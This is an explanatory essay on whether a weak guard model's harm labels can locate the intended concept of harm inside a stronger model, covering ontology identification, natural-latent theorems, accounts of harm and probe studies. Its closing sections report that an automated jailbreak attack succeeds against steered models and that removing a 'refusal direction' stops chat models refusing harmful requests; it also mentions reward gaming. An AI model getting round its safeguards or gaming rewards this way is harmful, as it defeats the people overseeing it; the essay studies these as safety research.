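# Can a weaker model's concept of harm pick out the right concept in a stronger model?

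## What is being matched and what counts as a correct match

Chatbot developers often place a small language model in front of a large one. The small model marks each request harmful or harmless, and the large model answers only the harmless ones. Suppose a developer now wants the large model to recognise harm too. The large model is more capable and probably distinguishes kinds of request that the small model lumps together. The easiest examples to get are the small model's verdicts. The developer can search the large model's internals for whatever correlates with the "harmful" verdicts, or train the large model to give the same verdicts. Either way, the developer is assuming that the small model's crude notion of harm will pick out the right notion in the large one.

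Small models that label harmful requests and detectors that read a larger model's internal state both exist already. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On a standard accuracy score for classifying requests, it comes within 1.7 points of the best of several rivals with 7 to 27 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes small detectors trained on a large model's internal state to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now runs detectors of this type in the public version of Gemini. The difficulty starts when the labels for such a detector come from a model like GLiGuard.

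The weak model mainly stands in for people, who cannot reliably judge, for instance, whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying a small-scale version of this problem by training a strong model on a weak model's labels and measuring how much better the strong model performed than the weak one.

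### Rules, directions and ontologies

A model here is a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as the text of a request, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of moderate size, the list has 4,096 entries. A label classifies an input, in this case as "harmful" or "harmless".

People use the word "concept" in two senses here. In the first, a concept is a rule that assigns a yes or a no to any request, so over a fixed collection of requests it amounts to the set that gets a yes. Any system that classifies requests as harmful or not has a concept of harm in this sense, even a keyword filter, and one can study that concept without examining the system's internals.

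A concept can also be a direction inside a model. The 4,096 activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so different inputs land at different points, and some directions through that space line up with recognisable properties. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes inputs about cats as scoring high along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", and so ending up close together. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes its current popularity to a 2022 formulation, which says that networks represent features of the input as directions, and adds that "feature" is hard to define.

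Such a direction for harm can be computed in a few lines of code. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages a model's activations over a set of unsafe prompts, subtracts the average over safe ones, and calls the result the safety direction. A linear probe is a related method that classifies activations by their position along a direction. It computes a score *w·x + b* from the activations *x*, using weights *w* and an offset *b* learned from labelled examples, and returns "unsafe" when the score is above zero.

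The direction can still change while the rule stays nearly the same. Tsatsos trained probes on four models and applied them, unchanged, to later models that developers had built from those four. The safety direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one, which started at around 0.9, moved by less than 0.03 on the main test set. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also points out that a flat boundary may separate the cases cleanly even though the model has no consistent direction that an engineer could use to manipulate the concept. In what follows, the rule is the more basic notion because developers ultimately care about which requests get through, and a direction is one place to look for the rule.

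A capable model's ontology is its many concepts and the relations among them. Two ontologies can describe the same things at very different levels of detail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a person who tracks a diamond using a few options, such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while a machine records what is at every point in space. No single entry in the machine corresponds to "inside the vault". The person's concept corresponds to a function of very many entries, which finds the diamond among the points and checks which option covers its position. The person's concept is coarse relative to the machine's because it groups together cases that the machine keeps separate. GLiGuard's "unsafe" label is coarse in the same way, because a request gets it whenever the model assigns the request to any harm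 category.

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, first met this mismatch as a problem about goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt to solve it. The paper considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc looked for a map φ from the new locations to the old ones, so that the old goal *U* could score a new location *s* as *U(φ(s))*. A computer search chose the map under which each version of the corridor best predicted movements and sensor readings in the other. This map matched the ends to the ends and split the middle location about evenly between two old ones, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end, where common sense would put it. But the result depends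 on the agent's sensors registering, in both versions, when it has reached an end. Harm has no equivalent signal, and the closest thing to one is the weak model's verdicts, some of which are wrong.

The puzzle is usually called the ontology identification problem. Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. A designer who wants an agent to make diamonds may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or may know (carbon atoms, each bound to four others) but not know where to find them in the agent's model of the world. Locating harm in a strong model involves a good deal of both kinds, although most of the attention goes to finding where the network represents it.

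### Two standards of correctness

A match could count as correct if the strong model's concept classifies cases the same way the weak model's concept does, or if it classifies them the way the weak model's concept was *meant* to. These two standards agree only if the weak model never makes a mistake.

Leo Gao's post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* illustrates the difference with trees. People follow some procedure to decide whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake will pass. The procedure, errors included, is therefore different from the concept people are trying to apply when they use it. Training a model to predict what people will call a tree rewards it for capturing the procedure. Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction between what a person *would* believe on seeing the evidence and what the person *should* believe.

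In ordinary engineering, it is surprisingly easy to switch from checking labels against trusted answers to checking them against another model's labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared several guard models against a benchmark with trusted answers to find a source of labels for training a small safety classifier. The best guard model scored 0.517 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper used its labels as the "authoritative training target". That teacher was larger than its pupil, the reverse of the case considered here, but the substitution of standards is the same. A pupil that matched all of the teacher's labels would have a perfect training score and would inherit every one of the teacher's disagreements with the benchmark.

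Burns and colleagues avoided confusing agreement with correctness by measuring both how often the strong model agreed with its weak teacher and how often it was right. In a few settings, the strong model's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

They could do this because they had the true answers. A developer can measure agreement with the weak model's verdicts just by running both models and counting matches. But measuring agreement with the intended concept requires clean labels, meaning labels from a source that can judge that concept correctly, and a developer with plenty of those wouldn't need the weak model.

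The intended concept may also be less definite than the phrase suggests. Arbital's article gives the example of an agent that wants diamonds and then discovers neutrons. Its original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, should count. The article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we learn that minds have parts, we have to decide which parts matter for personhood. Harm surely has similar unsettled cases. The people who built a guard model may never have decided whether instructions found in every public library count as help towards harm. If a strong model separates such instructions from rarer ones, the builders have to decide, because the old labels don't settle the question, however many there are.

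### A constructed example

The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 requests and a weak model with a single concept of harm. The example assumes that the intended concept counts a request as harmful if answering it would give someone real help towards doing harm.

| Group | Requests | Flagged by the weak model | Harmful in the intended sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: looks dangerous, and an answer would really help | 120 | 110 | yes |
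| B: sounds dangerous, but an answer would not help | 90 | 80 | no |
| C: looks innocent, but an answer would really help | 40 | 0 | yes |
| D: everything else | 750 | 10 | no |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |

The intended concept is A together with C. The weak model flags 200 of the 1,000 requests, of which 110 are harmful, and it misses 50 harmful ones, including everything in C. Its verdict is right for 860 requests, only 20 more than if it had flagged nothing.

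Group B has many real counterparts. XSTest, the prompt collection that Tsatsos used for training, pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" (a Python process is a running program) with the same question about a person. When Tsatsos tested the original models' probes on a separate collection of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of them, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The weak model in the example does much worse, flagging 80 out of 90. Group C probably has real counterparts in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble legitimate defensive ones and somewhat resemble everyday coding requests. A catch of exactly zero is an extreme setting that makes the consequences easy to follow, and real guard models presumably do better.

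### Three ways to fail

We assume the strong model has a separate concept for each of the groups A, B and C. A candidate is any of these concepts, or any combination of them, that might correspond to the weak model's "harmful". The intended concept is A combined with C, while A combined with B amounts to "sounds dangerous".

The wrong candidate, "sounds dangerous", matches the weak model's labels on 970 of the 1,000 requests, while the intended concept matches on 860. The 30 requests where "sounds dangerous" disagrees with the labels are 10 unflagged ones in A, 10 unflagged ones in B and 10 flagged ones in D. This is *distortion*, meaning that the labels fit a wrong candidate better than they fit the intended concept. A developer who picks the candidate that fits best will choose "sounds dangerous" and get a filter that blocks all 90 harmless requests in B and lets through all 40 harmful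 ones in C. More labels of the same kind do not help, because a hundred thousand requests in the same proportions would give the same match rates of 97% and 86%.

Because of distortion, the intended concept matches the weak model's labels only as often as the weak model is right, which here is 860 times. A candidate that matches more labels than that cannot be the intended concept, so a better fit beyond that point counts against it. We can only locate that point if we already know the weak model's accuracy.

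Now suppose the developer had collected only the obvious cases, the 870 requests in A and D. The two candidates classify these requests identically and each matches 850 labels, so the data favours neither. This is *underdetermination*, where the labels fit two or more candidates equally well. The candidates differ only on requests from B and C, which may arrive long after the developer has made the choice. If the developer adds requests from B and C but lets the weak model label them, the new labels favour the wrong candidate, and underdetermination turns into distortion. To identify the right candidate, the developer needs clean labels on some of those requests.

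The strong model may not contain the right concept at all. If it has nothing that separates group C from the harmless requests around it, then no combination of its concepts sorts the cases as intended, and the intended concept has *no counterpart*. The closest match might be group A alone, which is right about 960 requests and misses the other 40. Whether that is close enough depends on what is in the 40. The search does not reveal this problem, because some candidate always scores highest, and "sounds dangerous" still matches 970 labels, as it did before. Christiano and colleagues consider the limiting case, in which the model that best predicts the world uses no familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". It would then be unclear how a person could use that model to label anything beyond the raw observations.

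## When a stronger model must contain a counterpart

The constructed example assumed that the strong model has separate concepts for groups A, B and C. Before searching a real model for the right concept, a developer would want a reason to expect that the model has it, and good predictions alone don't provide one.

Suppose two programs forecast the flips of a coin. The first has a hidden variable for the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. It starts with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely and updates as the flips come in. The second only counts the heads and flips so far, and gives the next flip a probability of (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) of landing heads. The two programs assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flips, even though only the first has a variable for the bias.

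Models can make exactly the same predictions and still have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this problem. Quine also held that a sentence always has more than one possible translation. *Meta-Incommensurability* compares that thesis with the historian Thomas Kuhn's claim that rival scientific schools partly misunderstand each other. People can still compare such schools, most easily by how well they predict clearly defined phenomena, but that doesn't show which of their concepts correspond. Likewise, a strong model could predict what people will ask and what damage will follow from the answers without having a single part that sorts requests into harmful and harmless.

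In practice, concepts converge a good deal. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most possible meanings before they hear it. There is also evidence that different neural networks develop similar representations. It is still an open question when a stronger model *must* contain a counterpart to a weaker model's concept.

### One word for two quantities

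Sometimes a concept has two good counterparts and no fact settles which is the right one. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's mass is the same at every speed and that its momentum equals its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass is the same at every speed, but momentum equals relativistic mass times velocity, and relativistic mass increases with speed. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so treating them as one quantity caused no problems for centuries.

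The philosopher Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Newtonian "mass" doesn't determinately refer to either quantity and should be seen as *partially referring* to both.

The weak model's "harmful" is a bit like this. Its builders presumably believed that harmful requests look a certain way and that answering them helps people do damage. In groups A and D, the two beliefs agree about which requests are harmful. Once a strong model also distinguishes B and C, interpreting "harmful" as "sounds dangerous" keeps the first belief true, while interpreting it as the intended concept keeps the second true.

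But the builders can normally say which belief they would give up. If asked, they will say not to block a request that sounds alarming but helps nobody do anything bad. So the choice between those two candidates has an answer, and the only problem is that the labels don't contain it. Instructions available in any public library are closer to Field's case, because the builders may have no view on them.

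Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, suggests how to tell when an imprecise definition causes trouble. He starts from the idea that a theoretical word refers to whatever plays a certain role, if exactly one thing does. "Atom", for instance, might refer to whatever is the smallest chemically separable part of matter, differs from element to element and combines in whole-number ratios. Nobody has an exact list of which assumptions belong in such a definition. This hardly matters for atoms, since the same things satisfy all the plausible assumptions. It does matter for "belief" if our everyday idea of belief assumes an internal causal structure that the brain turns out to lack. Papineau concludes that there is then no determinate answer to whether beliefs exist. He recommends tightening the definition only in such cases.

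A more capable strong model is likely to raise more questions about harm that have no answer until someone decides them, because its ontology is more detailed. According to *Meaning spaces*, a word tends to keep its referent through a change of theory when the possible referents are few and far apart, and to shift when many are close together. A strong model that distinguishes dozens of kinds of assistance has many similar candidates for what "harmful" refers to.

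### The pointers problem

Alignment researchers met a version of this difficulty when they asked how an AI could learn what people value. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes people's values as depending on latent variables, which a model of the world infers rather than observes directly. Trees and a stranger's happiness are both latent variables in this sense, because a person sees only light and infers the rest. The problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's head.

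His opening example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures do include mass graves, probably from news reports, the person ranks the world low. The AI can explain all of these rankings by concluding that people object to genocides *in the news*. The person cared about the genocide itself, but the rankings only recorded an estimate of it. The weak model's labels for group C have the same defect, because they record how the requests looked.

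Some latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. Trees are a more hopeful case. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. Wentworth worries that an AI faces a bad choice between the person's model, which may predict poorly, and a better model in which the things the person cares about may be undefined.

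In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that finding the right variables in a very capable AI would be easy, because a person could just describe the concept in English. Wentworth answered that even if matching variables exist, a training signal can't refer to them until someone knows which ones they are or has another way of pointing to them. Another participant noted that "the AI understands me" can mean either that the AI connects the speaker's words to the same things in the world as the speaker does, or that it predicts very well how the speaker will react. Only the first gives a match with what the speaker meant.

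Later readers thought language models had largely settled the matter, since they do what people ask in ordinary English. They have a point, particularly about group B, since a current chatbot correctly treats killing a Python process as harmless. English works less well where the speaker's own concept fails. Another post on the forum imagines an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern listener could explain at length why souls are the wrong thing to ask about, or could guess what the altruist cares about and answer yes or no. The short answer is more useful, but the listener has then chosen what the question refers to. A strong model that rules on library instructions makes the same kind of choice for the people who built the filter.

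### Natural latents

In their paper, Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concept exists in another agent's model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this work to the pointers problem and says there may in principle be no faithful mapping between two ontologies. But the mathematics identifies a class of concepts for which one must exist.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observables, *X₁* and *X₂*, which might be what happens in two places or at two times. Alice can be the weak model, or the people it stands in for, and Bob the strong one. Alice's model contains a latent variable *W* and Bob's contains a latent variable *S*. The two models assign the same probability to every combination of *X₁* and *X₂*, but their latent variables may be completely different.

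A latent variable satisfies **mediation** if it accounts for everything the two observables have to do with each other. Formally, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent once we know *S*:

*P(X₁, X₂ | S) = P(X₁ | S) · P(X₂ | S)*

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A run of sixes makes another six more likely only because it is evidence about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from the run.

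A latent variable *W* satisfies **redundancy** if each observable alone determines it, so that *W = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)* for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. For example, the colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the detailed state of one chunk barely helps us predict the state of a distant one.

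Theorem 1 states that a mediating latent variable determines any redundant one. So if Bob's *S* mediates and Alice's *W* is redundant, *W* is a function of *S*. Intuitively, information can only get from *X₁* to *X₂* through *S*, and both observables carry *W*, so *S* must carry it too. In the exact case, this follows because *X₁* and *X₂* are independent given *S*, which makes *f₁(X₁)* and *f₂(X₂)* independent too. But both equal *W*, so they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so *W* has a single value for each value of *S*.

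Theorem 2 adds a converse. Suppose that both latent variables mediate and the two models agree on the observables. Then Alice can guarantee that *W* is a function of *S*, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if *W* is a natural latent. Theorem 1 gives the "if" direction. The "only if" direction holds because Bob could use a copy of *X₁* or a copy of *X₂* as his mediator. A copy of *X₁* mediates because *X₂* adds no information about *X₁* once *X₁* is known, and the same argument works for a copy of *X₂*. Alice must therefore be able to compute *W* from *X₁* alone and from *X₂* alone, which is the redundancy condition.

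The guarantee works for coarse concepts. *S* can be as detailed as we like, with thousands of separate variables, and *W* can be a simple yes or no that depends on many of them. *W* can therefore match many variables in *S*.

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the paper measures the shortfall with conditional entropy. *H(W | S)* is the average uncertainty about *W* that remains once we know *S*, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and zero means that *S* settles *W* completely. If *S* falls short of mediation by at most *ε₁* bits and either observable leaves at most *ε₂* bits of uncertainty about *W*, then

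*H(W | S) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂*

The paper works this out for a coin. Carol starts out treating every bias as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and *ε₁* is zero. The first batch determines its own majority, and the second usually has the same one. The majorities tend to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range, the second batch leaves Carol with roughly a full bit of uncertainty about the first majority. The exact average is 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two batches separately improves this to 0.058, because the first batch leaves no uncertainty.

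The theorem also covers the forecasting program that has no variable for the coin's bias. This program keeps only its count of heads from the first 1,000 flips, so the count mediates between the batches. The count also determines exactly whether most of those flips were heads. "Mostly heads" is therefore a function of each program's internals, even though those internals differ.

### How exact a shared concept can be

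Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows why, using two measures of shared information from the 1970s. The first is the size of the largest quantity that each of two observations determines with certainty on its own. The second is the size of the simplest quantity that makes the observations independent once it is known. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal.

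A small amount of noise can create a large gap between the information two people share statistically and the information both can extract. Suppose Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, so they share one bit by either measure. If a fresh coin flip replaces Bob's copy one time in a hundred, they still share 0.955 bits statistically. But every combination of values is now possible, so the only functions of their data that are *certain* to agree are constants, and the information both can extract drops from one bit to zero. Any realistic concept of harm is at least this noisy, so the approximate version of the theorem is the relevant one.

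*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) asks how small the errors can get together. It counts the part of a concept that an observer could learn only from the other observer's data as a remainder. For any two observers,

*Alice's remainder + Bob's remainder = (information in the concept − information the observations share) + mediation error*

When noisy observations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, no informative concept eliminates all the errors. Even as the two observations become nearly identical, the best concept that fully explains their agreement has a remainder approaching half a bit on each side.

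Long runs of a biased die give the same figure as the Gaussian case. If Alice and Bob each have a run of equal length, then seeing Bob's doubles Alice's sample, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her half a bit of information, however much data she already had. The series' *Introduction* describes the Gaussian case as a toy example, and nobody has computed the remainder for a concept like harm.

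### Testing the theorem on harm

Applying this to harm requires choosing the observables. *X₁* could reasonably be the wording of a request, and *X₂* what happens after someone gets an answer. The concept of harm then has to be redundant across the two. We can generously assume that we can always tell from the consequences whether the request was harmful.

The wording of a request doesn't settle whether it is harmful. In the constructed example, 210 requests look dangerous and 120 of those are harmful, while 790 look innocent and 40 of those are harmful. Before reading a request, we have 0.63 bits of uncertainty about whether it is harmful. If the wording shows only whether the request looks dangerous, reading it reduces this uncertainty to 0.44 bits on average. A little over half of those 0.44 bits comes from the innocent-looking requests, which include group C, and the rest comes from the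 dangerous-looking ones, which mix groups A and B.

Redundancy fails badly for harm. Putting 0.44 into the formula, with a strong model that mediates perfectly, gives a limit of 0.87 bits, which guarantees nothing because the concept contains only 0.63 bits. Treating the two observables separately lowers the limit to 0.44 bits, which guarantees a little under a third of the concept.

A sufficiently expert reader can recognize the harm from the wording. A chemist, for example, might see where an innocent-looking question leads. Under the expert's probabilities, harm may well be redundant. But the weak model's probabilities for *X₁* and *X₂* then differ from the expert's, because it assigns low probability to anything bad following from the requests in group C. The theorem applies only if both models assign the same probabilities to the observables, and theirs differ in exactly the cases we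 care about.

Mediation also fails for the weak model, but this matters less. A harmful request about poisons and one about malware lead to different consequences, so the word "harmful" can't account for the whole connection between wording and outcome. Theorem 1 requires only that the *strong* model's concepts account for that connection, which may be roughly true for a capable model.

A different choice of observables gives a stronger guarantee, but for the wrong concept. Let *X₁* be the first half of a long request and *X₂* the second half. A reader can often tell from either half that a request sounds dangerous, so "sounds dangerous" is close to redundant. Any strong model whose concepts explain how the two halves are related must therefore contain it, or something very near it. The intended concept has no such guarantee, because in group C neither half reveals anything about it.

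A strong model may still have the intended concept when redundancy fails. In that case, Theorem 2 implies only that some possible strong model would lack it, such as one whose latent variable is just a copy of the wording. The strong model in the example has a counterpart by assumption, but we couldn't have inferred that from the theorem.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function exists, and that function may be arbitrarily complicated. If harm could be computed from the wording, a strong model that only stored the wording would satisfy the theorem, and the function would have to include all the computation needed to judge harm. The theorem also doesn't identify the function. "A or B" and "A or C" are both simple functions of the strong model's concepts, so simplicity alone may not determine which is right. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents still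 have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Nearly the same predictions

The theorem applies only when two models agree exactly on the observables, which greatly limits its use because real models never do. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that near agreement isn't enough.

The counterexample is a communication line that carries a million bits. If the line works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent is the whole message. If the line is broken, the input and output are unrelated, and the natural latent is empty. Alice is almost certain that the line works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so only about 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none,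 even though both satisfy the natural latent conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

The post considers three possible solutions. The first is to use a different measure of how close two sets of predictions are, since the standard one treats Alice's and Bob's as close when they plainly aren't. The second is to assume that the world has a single true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural over it. The third is to require latents that still hold when an agent updates its beliefs.

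The authors got furthest with the third. Their construction draws a new value for each observable, given the values of the others, and treats the set of new values as the latent variable. In the counterexample, Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the observables differs by only about 100 bits. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind. They called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows, though this matters little when there are only two. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, an August 2024 follow-up, proves that if a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays natural when the proportions change, it is natural over each distribution in the mixture.

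The repair doesn't fully restore the 2025 theorems. The redrawn latents contain randomness, whereas the 2025 version of redundancy requires each observable to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell have put a $500 bounty on the open problem of whether a non-random latent can always do about as well. The 2026 work on Gaussians settles only that case, and its methods don't work for distributions like the one in the counterexample.

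Some readers of the 2024 post doubted that the sensitivity was a fault. A short scientific paper with one decisive experiment can rightly change how a field divides up its subject. A sensible agent that was unsure about the line might also keep two models and a probability for each, instead of using one latent for both. Others questioned whether two agents with mostly similar training data would ever differ as Alice and Bob do.

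The two models could differ about harm in a similar but milder way. Suppose the weak model gives every innocent-looking request a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to harm, when the true rate in the example is 40 in 790, but is otherwise as well informed as the strong model. By the measure that put Alice and Bob 50 bits apart, the two models are only 0.17 bits apart per request, yet the weak model misses all 40 requests in group C. A developer who wants to know whether the strong model distinguishes those requests from harmless ones that look similar has to examine the strong model itself.

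## How finely a stronger model divides harm

In the constructed example, a request either helps someone do harm or it doesn't, and the definition of harm doesn't matter. In ethics and law, the word has at least four meanings. A strong model's training data includes plenty of text that uses each of them, so the model may well represent them separately, while a guard model has a single label.

### Four meanings of harm

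On the most common account, the comparative one, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have argued instead that harming people means putting them in a bad state, such as pain or injury, whatever would have happened otherwise. Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposing someone to a risk is already a harm, even if nothing comes of it. Joel Feinberg, who was asking what the criminal law may forbid, counted as harm only those setbacks to a person's interests that also wrong the person. You can also wrong people without setting them back at all. In Arthur Ripstein's example, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves no trace.

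These accounts disagree about ordinary requests. Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how to open a lock, gets an answer and robs a house. The burglar also had a library book that explains the method, and would have used it if the chatbot had refused. On the comparative account, the answer did not harm the householder, because the burglary would have happened anyway. On the bad-state account, the answer did harm the householder, because it helped to bring about the loss. Builders who never decided whether giving instructions that are also available in a library counts as helping to cause harm have, in effect, never chosen between these accounts.

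*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formal definition under which the answer was harmful. An action harms someone, compared with some alternative, if the outcome is worse for that person than a default level of well-being, and if the action, rather than the alternative, caused that outcome instead of one that would have been better for them. The paper's test of causation lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we change the action. The book actually stayed in the bag. If we hold that fixed and take away the chatbot's answer, nobody opens the lock, so the answer caused the burglary.

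The default is meant to handle failures to help. Bradley (2012), in *Doing Away with Harm*, imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman had given him the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept. By the same reasoning, a chatbot harms everyone it could have helped and didn't. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by setting Robin's default at having no clubs. But someone has to choose the default, and a harm filter's labels don't record that decision either.

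Even complete statistics on outcomes can be insufficient to determine harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. But the second kills some patients who would have survived untreated, about 10% of all patients. A model could predict survival perfectly under both treatments without representing that difference.

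### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Experiments could test whether a model's internals follow any of these lines, but most have divided harm by topic instead. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different topic, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts about its topic and the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes' average accuracy on held-out text was about 0.90.

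The researchers then found that, at every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors (the paper's measure of variance). If the 55 vectors were equally long and equally similar to one another, 95% would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between each pair, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The model appears to have one concept of harm, with the topics as small variations on it.

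The shared safe prompts could produce much of this result by themselves. Suppose the 55 topics have nothing in common inside the model, so that the average activations for each topic and for the safe prompts form 56 points, all equally far apart. A direction that separates a topic from the safe prompts runs roughly from the safe point to the topic's point. Any two of these directions form two sides of an equilateral triangle, so they meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With 55 of them, one direction accounts for (1 + 54 × 0.5) / 55, or 51%, of the total. This calculation doesn't depend on the topics being harmful, so 55 unrelated hobbies would give the same figure.

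For one direction to account for 95% rather than 51%, the safe point in this simple geometry has to lie more than four times as far from the centre of the harmful topics as the topics themselves do. The harmful prompts must therefore share some property that the safe ones lack. That property could be harmfulness, but it could also be length, phrasing or any other difference between the two collections. One control would be to write prompts on 55 *harmless* topics in the style of the harmful ones and train probes on them against the same ten safe prompts. If one direction still accounted for 95%, the result would have little to do with harm.

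A better design gives each concept its own opposite. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had a language model write pairs of stories from a shared set-up. In one pair, an agent works honestly towards a goal in one story and games the reward in the other. They computed each direction by subtracting averages, as Tsatsos did, and they treat it as defined by the pair rather than by the concept alone. They also found that a direction needs far fewer stories to classify well than to be stable. With eight stories on each side, a random story from one side typically outscored a random one from the other 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two directions computed from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity was above 0.9. Shah and colleagues had ten prompts on each side, so their probes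 may classify well and still have directions that depend partly on which prompts were chosen. All 55 probes used the same ten safe prompts, so they would share some of this effect.

Some of the paper's own details make the single concept of harm look doubtful too. For each of several probes, the researchers listed the ten words that triggered it most strongly. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When the researchers grouped the probes by direction, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm at about the level of chance.

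The researchers next removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still averaged about 0.87. So more than one direction carries information that distinguishes the harmful prompts. This doesn't show that the model has more than one concept of harm, because a new probe can use any remaining difference between the two collections, including style.

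On new data, made up of 100 harmful requests and 100 school maths problems, the mean accuracy was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.90, because the new test pooled the 55 probes and flagged a prompt if any of them did. On Llama, the pooled probes wrongly flagged few maths problems but missed many harmful requests at the early and late layers.

School maths and everyday instructions are both very easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so the experiment roughly compares group A with group D from the constructed example. It has almost nothing like group B, whose requests sound dangerous but give no real help, or group C, whose requests look innocent but give real help. The common direction could therefore represent "sounds dangerous" just as easily as the intended concept, even if the safe prompts had no effect.

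### Recognising harm and refusing

Shah and colleagues also shifted activations along the common direction. On Llama, this reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%, but on Qwen2-7B the attack succeeded every time with or without the shift. This shows that the direction affects what Llama answers. But at least two internal states of a chat model could produce such an effect, since the model can represent a request as harmful and it can be about to refuse.

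*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in chat models' activations that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results do not show that the direction is the model's concept of harm.

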